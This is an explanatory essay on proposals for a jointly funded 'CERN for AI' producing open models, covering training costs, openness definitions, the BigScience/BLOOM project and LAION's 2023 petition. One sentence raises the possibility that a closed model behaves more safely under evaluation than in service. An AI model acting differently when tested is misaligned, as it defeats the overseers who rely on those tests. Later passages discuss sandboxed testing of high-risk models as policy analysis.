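# Public open-source AI models as the aim of a CERN for AI

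## Open models, public AI and the comparison with CERN

"CERN for AI" is a name for several proposals that governments pool their money for artificial intelligence projects that none of them would undertake alone, as European states did for particle physics. In one version, governments jointly pay to train large foundation models and release them free for anyone to download, inspect and adapt. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and other people then adapt them to many tasks, from translation to medical research.

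Supporters point out that a handful of companies train nearly all frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. The Public AI Network (2024), a loose coalition of researchers and policy specialists, expects these companies to follow earlier internet platforms by offering cheap services at first, then raising prices and letting quality decline once customers depend on them. The Network argues that regulation can slow this but gives citizens no way to direct how AI develops. Whether a jointly funded model would do better depends a good deal on what the governments pay for, because models are built in stages with quite different costs.

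### How a model is made, and what each stage costs

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous body of text, clean and filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It predicts each token in the text from the ones before it, and after every batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

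*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned with support from the think tank Open Future, describes this as the most resource-intensive stage. The reason is what researchers call scaling laws. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that performance improves predictably when developers increase the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing together, but that increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns. A common approximation puts training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, at six per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

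Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators (chips, usually GPUs, built for the calculations involved) running for weeks or months, according to *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one accelerator working for one hour. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has been allocated more than 10 million GPU-hours. Data and staff add to the cost, because even downloading and storing a large dataset is hard on ordinary equipment, and the run needs engineers who can keep a job of that size going on a supercomputer. Very low published cost figures deserve some caution. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for a training cost of $5.6 million, but Sieker and colleagues concluded that it had not shown that leading models could be trained with dramatically less computing.

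After pretraining, a model can reliably do little except continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. They first train it on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which people or other models rate its answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Leading companies have put more computing into this stage since 2024, but paying for chips is only part of the difficulty. Much of the useful feedback comes from people using the product, and companies keep it to themselves. Tan and colleagues think this gives closed laboratories a compounding advantage. That is a problem for a public laboratory, which starts with few users and therefore little feedback.

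Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes, so inference overtakes pretraining in total operations once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as it saw in pretraining. A popular model could realistically reach that point. Sieker and colleagues cite estimates that inference accounts for a third of AI-related energy use at Meta and as much as 60% at Google. Reasoning models, which work through several candidate answers before settling on one, raise the share further. A budget that covers only training leaves out inference, as well as the work of keeping the service running and spreading requests across machines.

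### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen family, but the training data and full training code may stay private. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or the means to rebuild it. One example is Apertus, Switzerland's public language model. Public AI, a nonprofit that runs such models for the public, put version 1.5 of Apertus online in July 2026.

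Many people call any model they can download "open source". Sieker and colleagues use "open model" when developers release the architecture, the weights and some documentation under an open-source licence, and "open source model" when they also release the code and data. Meta's Llama models do not meet even the looser definition, because Meta's licence restricts what users may do and, as Tan and colleagues point out, allows the company to revoke it. Some frameworks for measuring openness make finer distinctions, listing up to 16 components beyond the architecture and weights.

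For an outsider, the practical difference lies in what it is possible to check.

| What an outsider may want to check | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the model responds to chosen prompts | Yes, while the company allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Which version is under test | Often not | Yes, on one's own copy | Yes, on one's own copy |
| What happens inside the model as it computes | No | Yes | Yes |
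| What data it learned from | No | Rarely | Yes |
| How post-training shaped its behaviour | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Whether the training run gives the same result again | No | No | In principle, for the price of a second run |

Testers of a closed model often cannot tell whether it matches the one that customers use, or whether it behaves more safely under evaluation than in service. Open weights remove that doubt for anyone who runs their own copy. They also let outsiders study more than a model's outputs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, lets scientists examine and change the internal computations of open-weight models. Tan and colleagues describe this service in their paper, so they overstate the limits when they write that outsiders who have only the weights can do no more than observe outputs. But the weights do not include a record of how the model was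 trained. Outsiders cannot establish from them whether the training data included the test questions, or which private or copyrighted texts it included, and can only guess why the model refuses one request and grants another.

Full openness lets people answer those questions, though the last row of the table offers less than it seems to. Most people who doubt a developer's account of a large training run could not afford to repeat it, but they can search the data, read the code and repeat the procedure on a small scale.

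### What makes AI public

None of this determines who decides what to train, who pays to keep the model running or whether there will be a next version. The Public AI Network therefore considers "open source AI" an inadequate description of a public service and proposes three tests of its own.

*Public access* means that everyone can use the essential capabilities, free or at cost. Publishing code may not achieve this, because people also face barriers of language, geography and money. *Public accountability* means that the public has ultimate control, through a regulator, a public institution or something newer such as a citizens' assembly, and that developers change course when the public objects. The third test, *permanent public goods*, requires somebody to fund and maintain the system so that private owners cannot close it off once people rely on it, as the Network says happened to Twitter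 and Reddit. State ownership is the traditional way to secure this, but the Network does not insist on it.

A company's open-weight model does fairly well on the first test and poorly on the second. Its result on the third is mixed, because copies that people have already downloaded will survive, but nobody outside the company can make it publish a successor.

Sieker and colleagues also use three criteria but define them differently. *Public attributes* are openness, accessibility and interoperability. *Public functions* are contributions to public goals, such as spreading knowledge or supporting civic life. *Public control* covers public oversight, funding or production. They separate attributes from functions because a firm can use open software for purely private ends, and a closed system can serve a public purpose. They treat permanence as one aim of public control, not as a separate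 criterion.

The two definitions differ in two ways that matter for judging projects. The Network sets a minimum that a system either meets or doesn't, whereas Sieker and colleagues place projects on a "gradient of publicness" with six levels. PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released, is at the first level. OLMo, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, reaches only the fifth because the institute trained it on Google's machines, and Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reaches the sixth. The definitions also differ on control. Sieker and colleagues define public control as "public control, funding and/or production", so a model might qualify because a government funded it. The same model would fail the Network's test if citizens and their institutions had no say over it afterwards. Both definitions describe AI that has public money or support, is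 open to everyone and is accountable to public institutions.

### Weights as a public good

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and non-excludable when nobody can keep people from using it. A good with both properties, such as street lighting, is a public good. Model weights are non-rival whoever owns them, because downloading the file does not use it up. Whether they are excludable depends on the owner. A company that keeps the weights on its servers can turn people away, which makes a closed model a club good, like a subscription television channel. Once the owner has published the weights under a permissive licence, copies circulate and exclusion is no longer practical.

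Suppose that training a model costs *F* and each additional copy costs almost nothing. Any price above zero then excludes people who could have benefited at nobody's expense, while a price of zero recovers none of *F*. The case for public funding is that a government can pay *F* out of taxes, whereas a company must restrict access or have some other reason to pay. But a free model also benefits people in other countries, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay first, which is an argument for several governments sharing the cost.

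However, it covers only *F*. If answering one request costs *c*, then serving *n* requests costs *F* + *cn*, and the computing that *cn* pays for behaves like an ordinary private good. An accelerator working on one person's request has less capacity for everyone else's, and its owner can refuse people who don't pay. Tan and colleagues therefore class large models as "impure public goods". They compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything.

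The Network, citing a seminar by Magnus Sahlgren on the Swedish language model GPT-SW3, says that public projects without public computing have to publish their weights because they have no other way to get the model to users. The developers can then remain dependent on outside funding while commercial hosts earn money by running the model.

The impurity is more serious for large models. A small model runs on a laptop that its user already owns, but a large one needs a host, and Tan and colleagues want public money to cover inference, post-training and data as well as pretraining. (Tan works for the Public AI Network and for Current AI, a nonprofit that funds such work, and so is not a neutral party.) Tan and colleagues answer the objection that commercial hosts already run open models at affordable prices by arguing that hosts can withdraw a service or change its terms. This seems right,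 but users of an open model can take the same weights to another host, which customers of a closed model can't do. The stronger reason for public hosting is probably that developers get feedback from users.

### What the proposal borrows from CERN

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, and the convention came into force in September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, all of which contribute to capital and operating costs. Each has one vote in the Council, which adopts the budget, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The contributions pay for shared equipment that no one country could afford, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that first started up in 2008. The convention, quoted in CERN's *Our History*, rules out work for military requirements and requires results to be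 "published or otherwise made generally available".

Supporters of public AI want to copy CERN's joint funding and its duty to publish, but with weights, code and data instead of physics papers. They follow its model of a single large machine less closely. Europe already has several large public supercomputers, which the EU and member countries buy and share through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC, and model builders apply for time on them. Other people use "CERN for AI" to mean a secured laboratory for safety research, a joint project to build the most advanced AI, or a programme to make European industry more competitive. Chatham House has examined a version of the safety laboratory, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led allied partnership to build the most advanced AI.

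The comparison with CERN is weak in a few respects. Reading a physics paper costs almost nothing, while a model needs computing power every time someone uses it. CERN can avoid military work by choosing its own research, but a laboratory that publishes weights cannot choose who runs them. A public AI laboratory may also have to compete with companies building larger models, whereas CERN has never had to compete with companies building larger colliders. Chatham House doubted that an AI safety institute would control the most capable systems and thought that falling behind could make it harder to recruit researchers. Both concerns apply at least as much to an institute meant to release good models. An AI laboratory could expand faster than CERN, however, because a computing centre can grow by adding chips, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took over a decade to design and build.

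The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) cites one study's estimate that a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Current AI, whose backers include France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, is building a free public alternative to the big companies' models. In July 2026 it had commitments of $400 million, around a hundredth of that estimate (Stanciuc, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, 2026).

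## BigScience and BLOOM: a volunteer collaboration on a French public supercomputer

BigScience was a research collaboration that ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on a supercomputer owned by the French state. BLOOM is now mostly of historical interest because other models overtook it long ago, but the project was one of the first serious attempts to make a large open model with public computing, and its organisers documented the work unusually well.

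BigScience's *Introduction* says the project "takes inspiration from scientific creation schemes" such as CERN and the Large Hadron Collider, where open collaborations build large things that a whole research field can use. BigScience objected that companies trained the biggest language models in private. Outside researchers couldn't examine the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, and several companies were using energy to train very similar models.

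BigScience adopted CERN's model of open collaboration but had no treaty or joint budget, because a single government supplied the computing. It was probably more like one of the experiments at CERN, where scientists from many universities share a machine that somebody else runs.

### The machine and the grant

The supercomputer, Jean Zay, belongs to GENCI, the French public body for high-performance computing. IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, operates it. In late 2020 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began talking with people at GENCI and IDRIS about what AI researchers could do with Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 GPUs. According to BigScience's *Short history*, Hugging Face and a group of French researchers applied for 5 million hours of computing in February 2021.

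The final training run used about a fifth of that. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run occupied 384 Nvidia A100 accelerators for about three and a half months, or 1,082,990 GPU-hours. One or two accelerators failed each week, but the team lost little time because it had four spare servers and saved its progress every three hours. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* puts the training at 5 million hours, which was probably the allocation for the whole project.

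Most of the project's computing went on work other than the final training run. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that this run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions, while trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. On the model's information page, BigScience (2022) put the cost of training, including preliminary experiments, at the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, a figure that excludes contributors' time.

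BigScience also benefited from the extension of Jean Zay in early 2022, which it did not have to pay for. In trials with a 104-billion-weight model on older chips, training broke down irreversibly, probably because some values grew too large for the chips' number format. The A100s support a format with a much wider range, and the problem went away. Philippe Lavocat, GENCI's chief executive, called the extension a crucial factor in the project's success.

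### Who did the work, and who decided

More than 1,200 people registered for the project, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work to only 365 of them (*BigScience*, 2022). Contributors lived in 38 countries, most commonly the United States. They organised themselves into 10 working groups, later 30, covering data, model design, engineering, evaluation, ethics and law. Only 24 people answered a closing survey, and most of them had joined as unpaid volunteers.

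BigScience was supposed to make decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group was expected to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by the decision or had relevant expertise, and the chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks. This worked less well near deadlines, when Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Two of the company's employees, one of them full-time, also managed the project, so it was only partly a volunteer collaboration. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without the company's help.

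The organisers repeatedly considered setting up a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff, but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let researchers at companies join without getting a formal agreement through their management. But it made taking part harder for companies with cautious legal departments, and BigScience could not pay contributors or buy data licences.

### The data

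BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and soon widened the list. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it, provided they chose the sources and guided the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters for each language, a task developers often leave to automatic tools.

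The text in ROOTS is much less balanced across languages than the number of languages suggests. English accounts for about 30% of it, while about twenty African languages of the Niger-Congo family together account for 0.4 gigabytes, roughly 1/4,000 of the total. Volunteers identified 252 sources, but a model this large needed more text than they could collect, so 38% of ROOTS came from an existing archive of web pages.

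The timetable on Jean Zay also forced the groups to work in parallel on tasks that should have followed one another. One group designed an international organisation through which the owners of texts could control their use, but BigScience could not fully establish it before training began. Because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original holders, BigScience could publish only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS. It invited researchers who needed the rest to apply for access. BLOOM is close to fully open, but outsiders cannot simply download all its training data.

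BLOOM was also too big for its data. It was trained on 366 billion tokens, about two per weight. Shortly after the run began, researchers at DeepMind published new scaling laws under which a model should be trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which could make little difference. The run took about 4 × 10²³ operations, and a smaller model trained on more text would probably have performed better with the same amount of computation.

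### A licence that forbids some uses

Anyone may download BLOOM's weights for free, modify them and share them, but BigScience released them under its own Responsible AI License (RAIL), which has 13 restrictions on use. BigScience's list of misuses includes disinformation, harassment, surveillance without consent, and publishing generated text without attributing it to the model. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants based the restrictions partly on their own opinions and scientific evidence, and partly on the EU's AI Act, then a draft. The same terms apply to anyone who adapts the weights or trains another model on BLOOM's outputs. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

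These restrictions keep BLOOM from being open source in the strict sense, which requires that people may use a system for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Its volunteers tested the definition on existing models and, as the Initiative reports in *What's Open Source AI?*, concluded that BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed, so the data that BigScience couldn't publish apparently didn't disqualify it.

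Some people think this verdict undervalues what BigScience released. In the Initiative's forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a commenter argued that the licence mainly limits the freedom to use the weights. Because BigScience also shared its code and data collection methods, the commenter said, anyone with enough computing power could train their own model and do as they liked with it. This is a reasonable point about openness, although anyone doing so would first have to replace part of ROOTS.

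It is less clear what the restrictions achieved. BigScience could not see who was running its weights, and as an informal group it could not sue anyone in its own name. Spammers had little reason to worry about the licence, though it may well have worried companies' lawyers. BigCode, a follow-up project that builds models for writing software, later revised the terms, partly to address companies' concerns, according to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023).

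### How good BLOOM was

BLOOM is most naturally compared with GPT-3 and with OPT, a 175-billion-weight model that Meta released in May 2022. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. OpenCodePapers' *Multi task language understanding on MMLU* lists scores of 39.1% for BLOOM, 39.7% for GPT-3 and 36% for a 66-billion-weight version of OPT. Different teams measured these scores, so the gap between BLOOM and GPT-3 is weak evidence that GPT-3 is better.

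BLOOM was far better than OPT at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, it solved 15.5% at the first attempt and the largest OPT model solved none. But GPT-NeoX, an open model with only 20 billion weights, solved 15.4%, and the 12-billion-weight version of OpenAI's specialised Codex solved 28.8%. On English language-understanding tasks, BLOOM generally trailed OPT when the prompt contained no example, and matched or beat it when the prompt contained one. Neither of these language-understanding comparisons is very informative, because both models averaged close to chance on most of the tasks.

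The work on languages had uneven results in translation. Le Scao and colleagues compared BLOOM with M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. From Swahili into English, BLOOM scored 37.4 and M2M-100 scored 30.4. From Yoruba, another African language in ROOTS, BLOOM scored only 4.1, so including a language in the training data did not guarantee that the model would be useful in it.

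In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford team independently ran 30 models through the same English tests. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and somewhat less accurate than OPT. The team credited BLOOM, OPT and a third new open model with greatly reducing the gap between open and closed models over the previous year, but closed models were still consistently ahead. By the time BigScience had roughly matched GPT-3, OpenAI already had a better model, text-davinci-002, which had undergone post-training. It came first in all nine question-answering tests, and in six of them no open model reached the top three.

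BigScience also did some post-training, producing BLOOMZ by training BLOOM on worked tasks from 83 datasets. This made the model much better at following instructions without an example. But others were getting more from post-training with far less computing. In October 2022, three months after BLOOM's release, Google's Flan-T5-Large scored 40.5% on MMLU with 780 million weights, less than half a percent as many as BLOOM.

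### After the release

BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022, while BLOOM was still training. The model came out in July, and although several working groups continued for a while, nobody had lasting responsibility for it, so its information page went out of date. The page is still dated 6 July 2022. According to a warning there, BigScience removed most of the test results because they were wrong and the evaluation group hadn't approved them. BigScience promised corrections, but they never appeared on the page. The page also still lists the estimate of carbon emissions as "forthcoming", years after Le Scao and colleagues published one. One person employed to maintain BLOOM could have fixed both problems in a few days.

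Running the model was also left to others. The French grant had covered training and experiments but did not provide a place where the public could use the model. The weights take up 329 gigabytes, and BigScience used 16 GPUs on Google's cloud when it measured the emissions of a live service.

No one has a good count of how many people have used BLOOM. Its Hugging Face page showed 11,914 downloads in a recent month. That figure may include automated downloads, and it leaves out the smaller versions and anyone who used a copy hosted elsewhere. Some academic interest has lasted, since the University of Massachusetts put a copy on its research cluster as late as September 2025. Open models normally fall out of fashion. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that developers gather around a new model and soon leave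 for the next, and that 1% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99% of the downloads.

What happened after BLOOM mostly supports the view that a temporary collaboration on borrowed public computing could produce one large model but had no institution to maintain it. The organisers had written that they might repeat the workshop if it succeeded, and almost 70% of those who answered the closing survey would have joined a follow-up, yet there was no second BLOOM. The work continued in narrower projects, including BigCode, BigLAM and a consortium on speech and text funded by the European Commission. BigCode released two generations of its StarCoder models, so a loose collaboration can produce more than one model, although BigCode had two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, to lead it.

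The project also produced datasets, software and at least 16 papers. Tan and colleagues count it among the grassroots efforts on public machines that led to a wave of later open work, along with those of LAION, a nonprofit that trained image and audio models on German and Italian supercomputers. They don't estimate how much of the credit belongs to BigScience. Still, the organisers had said they would judge the project by its long-term influence on how researchers work, and by that standard it did better than BLOOM's test scores suggest.

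A permanent staff would have helped only up to a point, because maintenance could not have kept a 2022 model competitive. Staying competitive would have required training a successor every year or so, with new data and a new grant of computing time for each. The Jean Zay supercomputer was still running, and more than a thousand research projects used it in 2022. But BigScience lacked an organisation that could keep applying for time on the machine and pay people to use it. The Swiss universities behind Apertus already had such an organisation.

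## The 2023 LAION petition for an international open-source supercomputing facility

BigScience had trained BLOOM on one country's supercomputer. On 29 March 2023, eight months after BLOOM came out, LAION asked a group of governments to build a much larger machine together and use it for open models. Nobody built it, but LAION specified 100,000 accelerators, so it is possible to estimate what such a facility could have trained and what it would have cost.

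### LAION and its borrowed machines

Seven people founded LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, as a German non-profit in the summer of 2021. They included Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches computer science in Hamburg, and Jenia Jitsev, who leads a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Jitsev said in *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, an interview published by Jülich's parent organisation, Helmholtz, that the founders wanted something like OpenAI's image generator DALL-E that scientists could take apart and study.

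LAION's best-known work is LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion images with captions, distributed as links to the images. LAION took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed those in which the caption didn't fit the image. It did this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that judges how well images and texts match, so the open dataset depended on a company's willingness to release a model. Later tests showed that the method works without the filter, but less well. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on LAION's data.

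LAION also trained its own open versions of CLIP on JUWELS Booster, the accelerator section of Jülich's supercomputer. Even a fairly small pretraining run of this kind takes 300,000 GPU-hours, or 34 years on a single accelerator. Jitsev told Helmholtz that the resulting models did about as well as those of companies like OpenAI at recognising things without further training. The dataset also won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

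But JUWELS had only about 4,000 accelerators, and LAION had to apply for time on it like other users. In *Open-source AI*, an article for the German technology site heise, Hahn reported Jitsev's view that even the largest public machines were too small compared with those in industrial laboratories.

### What the petition asked for

In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and any other willing countries to pay for a single facility comparable to CERN, with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

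The oversight clause matters most for whether the facility would have been public in the Public AI Network's sense, but it is the least developed part of the petition. Schuhmann and colleagues proposed no equivalent of CERN's Council. They didn't specify which institutions would oversee the facility, what would happen when those institutions disagreed, or how the countries would split the cost.

The petition was more definite about openness. The facility would release open-source models that handle text, audio, video and program code, and researchers would get access to the training data. This comes close to the definition of a fully open model, although giving researchers access to the data is a weaker commitment than publishing it. BigScience had ended up with a similar arrangement for its ROOTS training data.

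The data also provoked some of the angriest objections. In the openPetition debate on *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), several commenters accused LAION of building its datasets from artists' work without permission, and another asked what the new facility would train on. Schuhmann and colleagues had not addressed this. A public facility would probably have found such complaints harder to deal with than LAION did, because governments that enforce copyright law can't easily ignore them when they concern their own laboratory.

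The economic argument was that small and medium-sized companies and government bodies could adapt the models to their own needs while keeping control of the weights and their data. In Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, an interview with LAION's founders a few weeks later, Schuhmann called it illusory to expect to earn back the cost of training a foundation model, open or closed, so taxpayers would have to pay first. Jitsev expected companies to build businesses on top of the models, as they have done with the Linux operating system. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, added that laboratories were wasting energy by training on similar data because they couldn't use each other's models.

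The comparison with Linux is limited because thousands of companies and volunteers can each improve a few lines of Linux, but a small company can't contribute a few hours of a training run. The public would therefore have to pay for each new model as well as the first. LAION also asked for a research machine and made no provision for running the models for the public. A small firm would have got the weights free and then paid someone for inference.

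The supercomputer also would not have supplied the human feedback that post-training needs. LAION was collecting some of this feedback separately through OpenAssistant, an open counterpart to ChatGPT that it released in April 2023. Volunteers wrote sample answers and rated each other's.

A comment on openPetition under the name of Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher in Oregon, raised a technical objection that I would call the best if part of it were not so easy to answer.

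The comment supported building such a facility but criticized the petition for overselling large language models, which it considered too untruthful for most uses, and called for more varied approaches. A shared computer can serve many approaches, though, if whoever allocates its time doesn't give it all to one giant model.

### The argument against a pause

A week before the petition, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly.

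Schuhmann and colleagues called the proposal to slow AI research "understandable but untenable". Analytics India Magazine quoted a harsher version, "misguided approach". They argued that companies or states would continue developing AI in secret, while public researchers would no longer be able to examine advanced systems. Publicly funded safety laboratories, they argued, would address the risks without slowing progress.

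The claim about secrecy is partly right. A government can't easily inspect a rival's computing centres, so a pause among willing countries might have let an unwilling one catch up. The claim is less convincing for companies. LAION's own founders thought a model like GPT-4 needed about 25,000 accelerators in one place, which a company would struggle to hide from its own government. Much of the work was also already secret. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, design and training data, as LAION complained at the time.

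The claim about public research is weaker. The proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no public laboratory was close to training one. Researchers could have kept studying every model they had. A six-month pause would also have ended long before anyone could build LAION's facility, so governments could have supported both. The two would have conflicted only if the pause had lasted much longer.

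The two sides disagreed mainly about whether safety research could keep up with more capable models. Schuhmann and colleagues assumed that it could, given enough computing and openness, and didn't discuss what should happen if their laboratories found a danger that they couldn't fix. Some commenters on openPetition objected that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent system and that it made no sense to speed up. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald took LAION's side, telling Hahn that algorithms have no intentions or instinct for power, whereas their makers have plenty. This is a reason to worry about the makers, but not much of a reason to dismiss the commenters' objection, since a system can do damage without anything like a human desire for power.

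### Open release and secured laboratories

Schuhmann and colleagues also left a tension in the petition unresolved. They wanted the facility to release its models to everyone, but they also wanted leading experts to carry out "high-risk developments" in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for biological research. The results would be available to researchers and society at large.

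One way to reconcile these aims is to follow biological laboratories, which publish their findings about a dangerous virus but keep the virus locked up. An AI laboratory could likewise publish what it learned about a dangerous model and withhold the weights. This fits the petition's wording, because the results of safety research need not include weights. But some findings would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable method for getting a model to help with an attack.

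The harder case is a model that the facility trains for general release and that turns out to be dangerous. Somebody would have to judge the danger before publication, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Schuhmann and colleagues referred to developments that would predictably do serious harm "according to broad scientific consensus". They didn't set a threshold or name anyone to apply it, and scientists may be slow to reach consensus on a new model. They evidently thought GPT-4 safe enough to release, since they wanted open models of that kind.

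LAION returned to the problem a month later in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which proposed that researchers test the highest-risk systems in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strong security controls. The proposal makes it clearer that testing would come before release, but leaves it unclear whether a model that did badly would stay in the sandbox. A rule that held back the most dangerous models would be workable, but the public might then not get the strongest models it had paid for.

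### What 100,000 accelerators could do, and what they would cost

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100,000 accelerators running all year provide 876 million GPU-hours. The table compares this machine with JUWELS, treating all accelerators as equally fast. The last row assumes that OpenAI used 25,000 accelerators for eight weeks. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Hahn reported an estimate of about 25,000 accelerators for "several weeks".

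| Training run | GPU-hours | On JUWELS (4,000 accelerators) | On LAION's facility (100,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fairly small LAION run | 300,000 | 3 days | 3 hours |
| BLOOM's final run | 1.08 million | 11 days | 11 hours |
| A run of 10 million GPU-hours, about what Apertus took | 10 million | 104 days | 4 days |
| GPT-4, on the assumption above | 33.6 million | 350 days | 14 days |

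A single run would take longer than the last column shows. At the rate at which BLOOM's accelerators failed, a run across 100,000 would lose one every 20 to 40 minutes, so saving progress every three hours, as BigScience did, would be far too infrequent. Adding accelerators also brings diminishing returns, because they spend more of their time exchanging results. Projects also need computing time beyond the final run. BLOOM's final run used about a fifth of the project's allocation, and at that ratio a model whose final run took 10 million accelerator-hours would occupy the facility for about three weeks in all.

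LAION wanted several groups to run large experiments at the same time, rather than give the whole machine to one model. 100,000 accelerators would have been enough for four runs of GPT-4's estimated size. Research groups would apply for time as they do at an ordinary computing centre, and large joint projects would get priority. Hahn suggested BigScience as a template for this.

The supercomputer would have to be in one place. Jitsev estimated that splitting 25,000 accelerators among five sites would make training at least ten times slower, because of delays in the connections between them. But Schölkopf thought EU countries were unlikely to agree quickly on a site, and he preferred several clusters about the size of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Those would have been easier to negotiate, but none could have trained the largest models alone.

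The best available basis for a price is Schuhmann's estimate, in the same interview, that a supercomputer with 25,000 GPUs would cost around €2 billion. That is €80,000 per accelerator, well above the 2023 price of the chip alone, so it presumably includes servers, networking and perhaps the building. At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would cost about €8 billion. This is a rough figure based on an estimate by someone who co-wrote the petition, and a buyer of that size might have got a discount or had to pay extra for earlier delivery.

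Electricity would cost much less than keeping the hardware up to date. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew one kilowatt, the facility would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about €88 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing the hardware every five years would cost €1.6 billion a year. LAION requested the facility without stating a budget for these replacements.

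Companies soon overtook LAION's proposed minimum of 100,000 accelerators. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 2024, and by late 2025 Amazon was running nearly 500,000 of its own chips for Anthropic. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated that a public project would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two GPUs, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Going by Nvidia's published speeds, that is around ten times the computing power of 100,000 H100s, the best Nvidia accelerators on the market when LAION wrote its petition. A facility built to LAION's minimum in 2023 would still have been very useful for research in 2026, but it would have needed several times as many chips to keep up with the companies.

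### What happened to the petition

LAION hoped for 10,000 signatures but received 3,627. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* reported more than 2,000 early in the campaign, mostly from the United States and Germany. Among the prominent signatories, Hahn listed Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks; Thomas Wolf, who had started the talks that led to BLOOM; and Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion. Several supporters worked on products that would have benefited from free models, which makes their support less surprising, though it doesn't make them wrong.

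openPetition, the German website that hosted the petition, gives its status as "not submitted" and "failed". This looks like a rejection, but it probably isn't one. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Parlamentarische und außerparlamentarische Online-Petitionsportale im Vergleich* (2015), a comparison of petition sites by the German parliament's research service, authors have to deliver their petitions themselves and mark the outcome themselves. The site's guide for petitioners, openPetition's *handing over*, likewise tells them to update the status after delivery. The same pair of labels appears on openPetition's *Hands Off the Only Free Teaching/Learning Platform for Students and Lecturers!* (2024), an unrelated petition with six signatures.

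openPetition lists the petition as "not submitted", most likely because nobody at LAION recorded a delivery. The site also gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, which contradicts that status. This may be the date the collection closed, since LAION had planned to collect signatures for about two months. Delivering the petition would have been awkward anyway, because it was addressed to the EU and four countries, which had no joint body to receive it.

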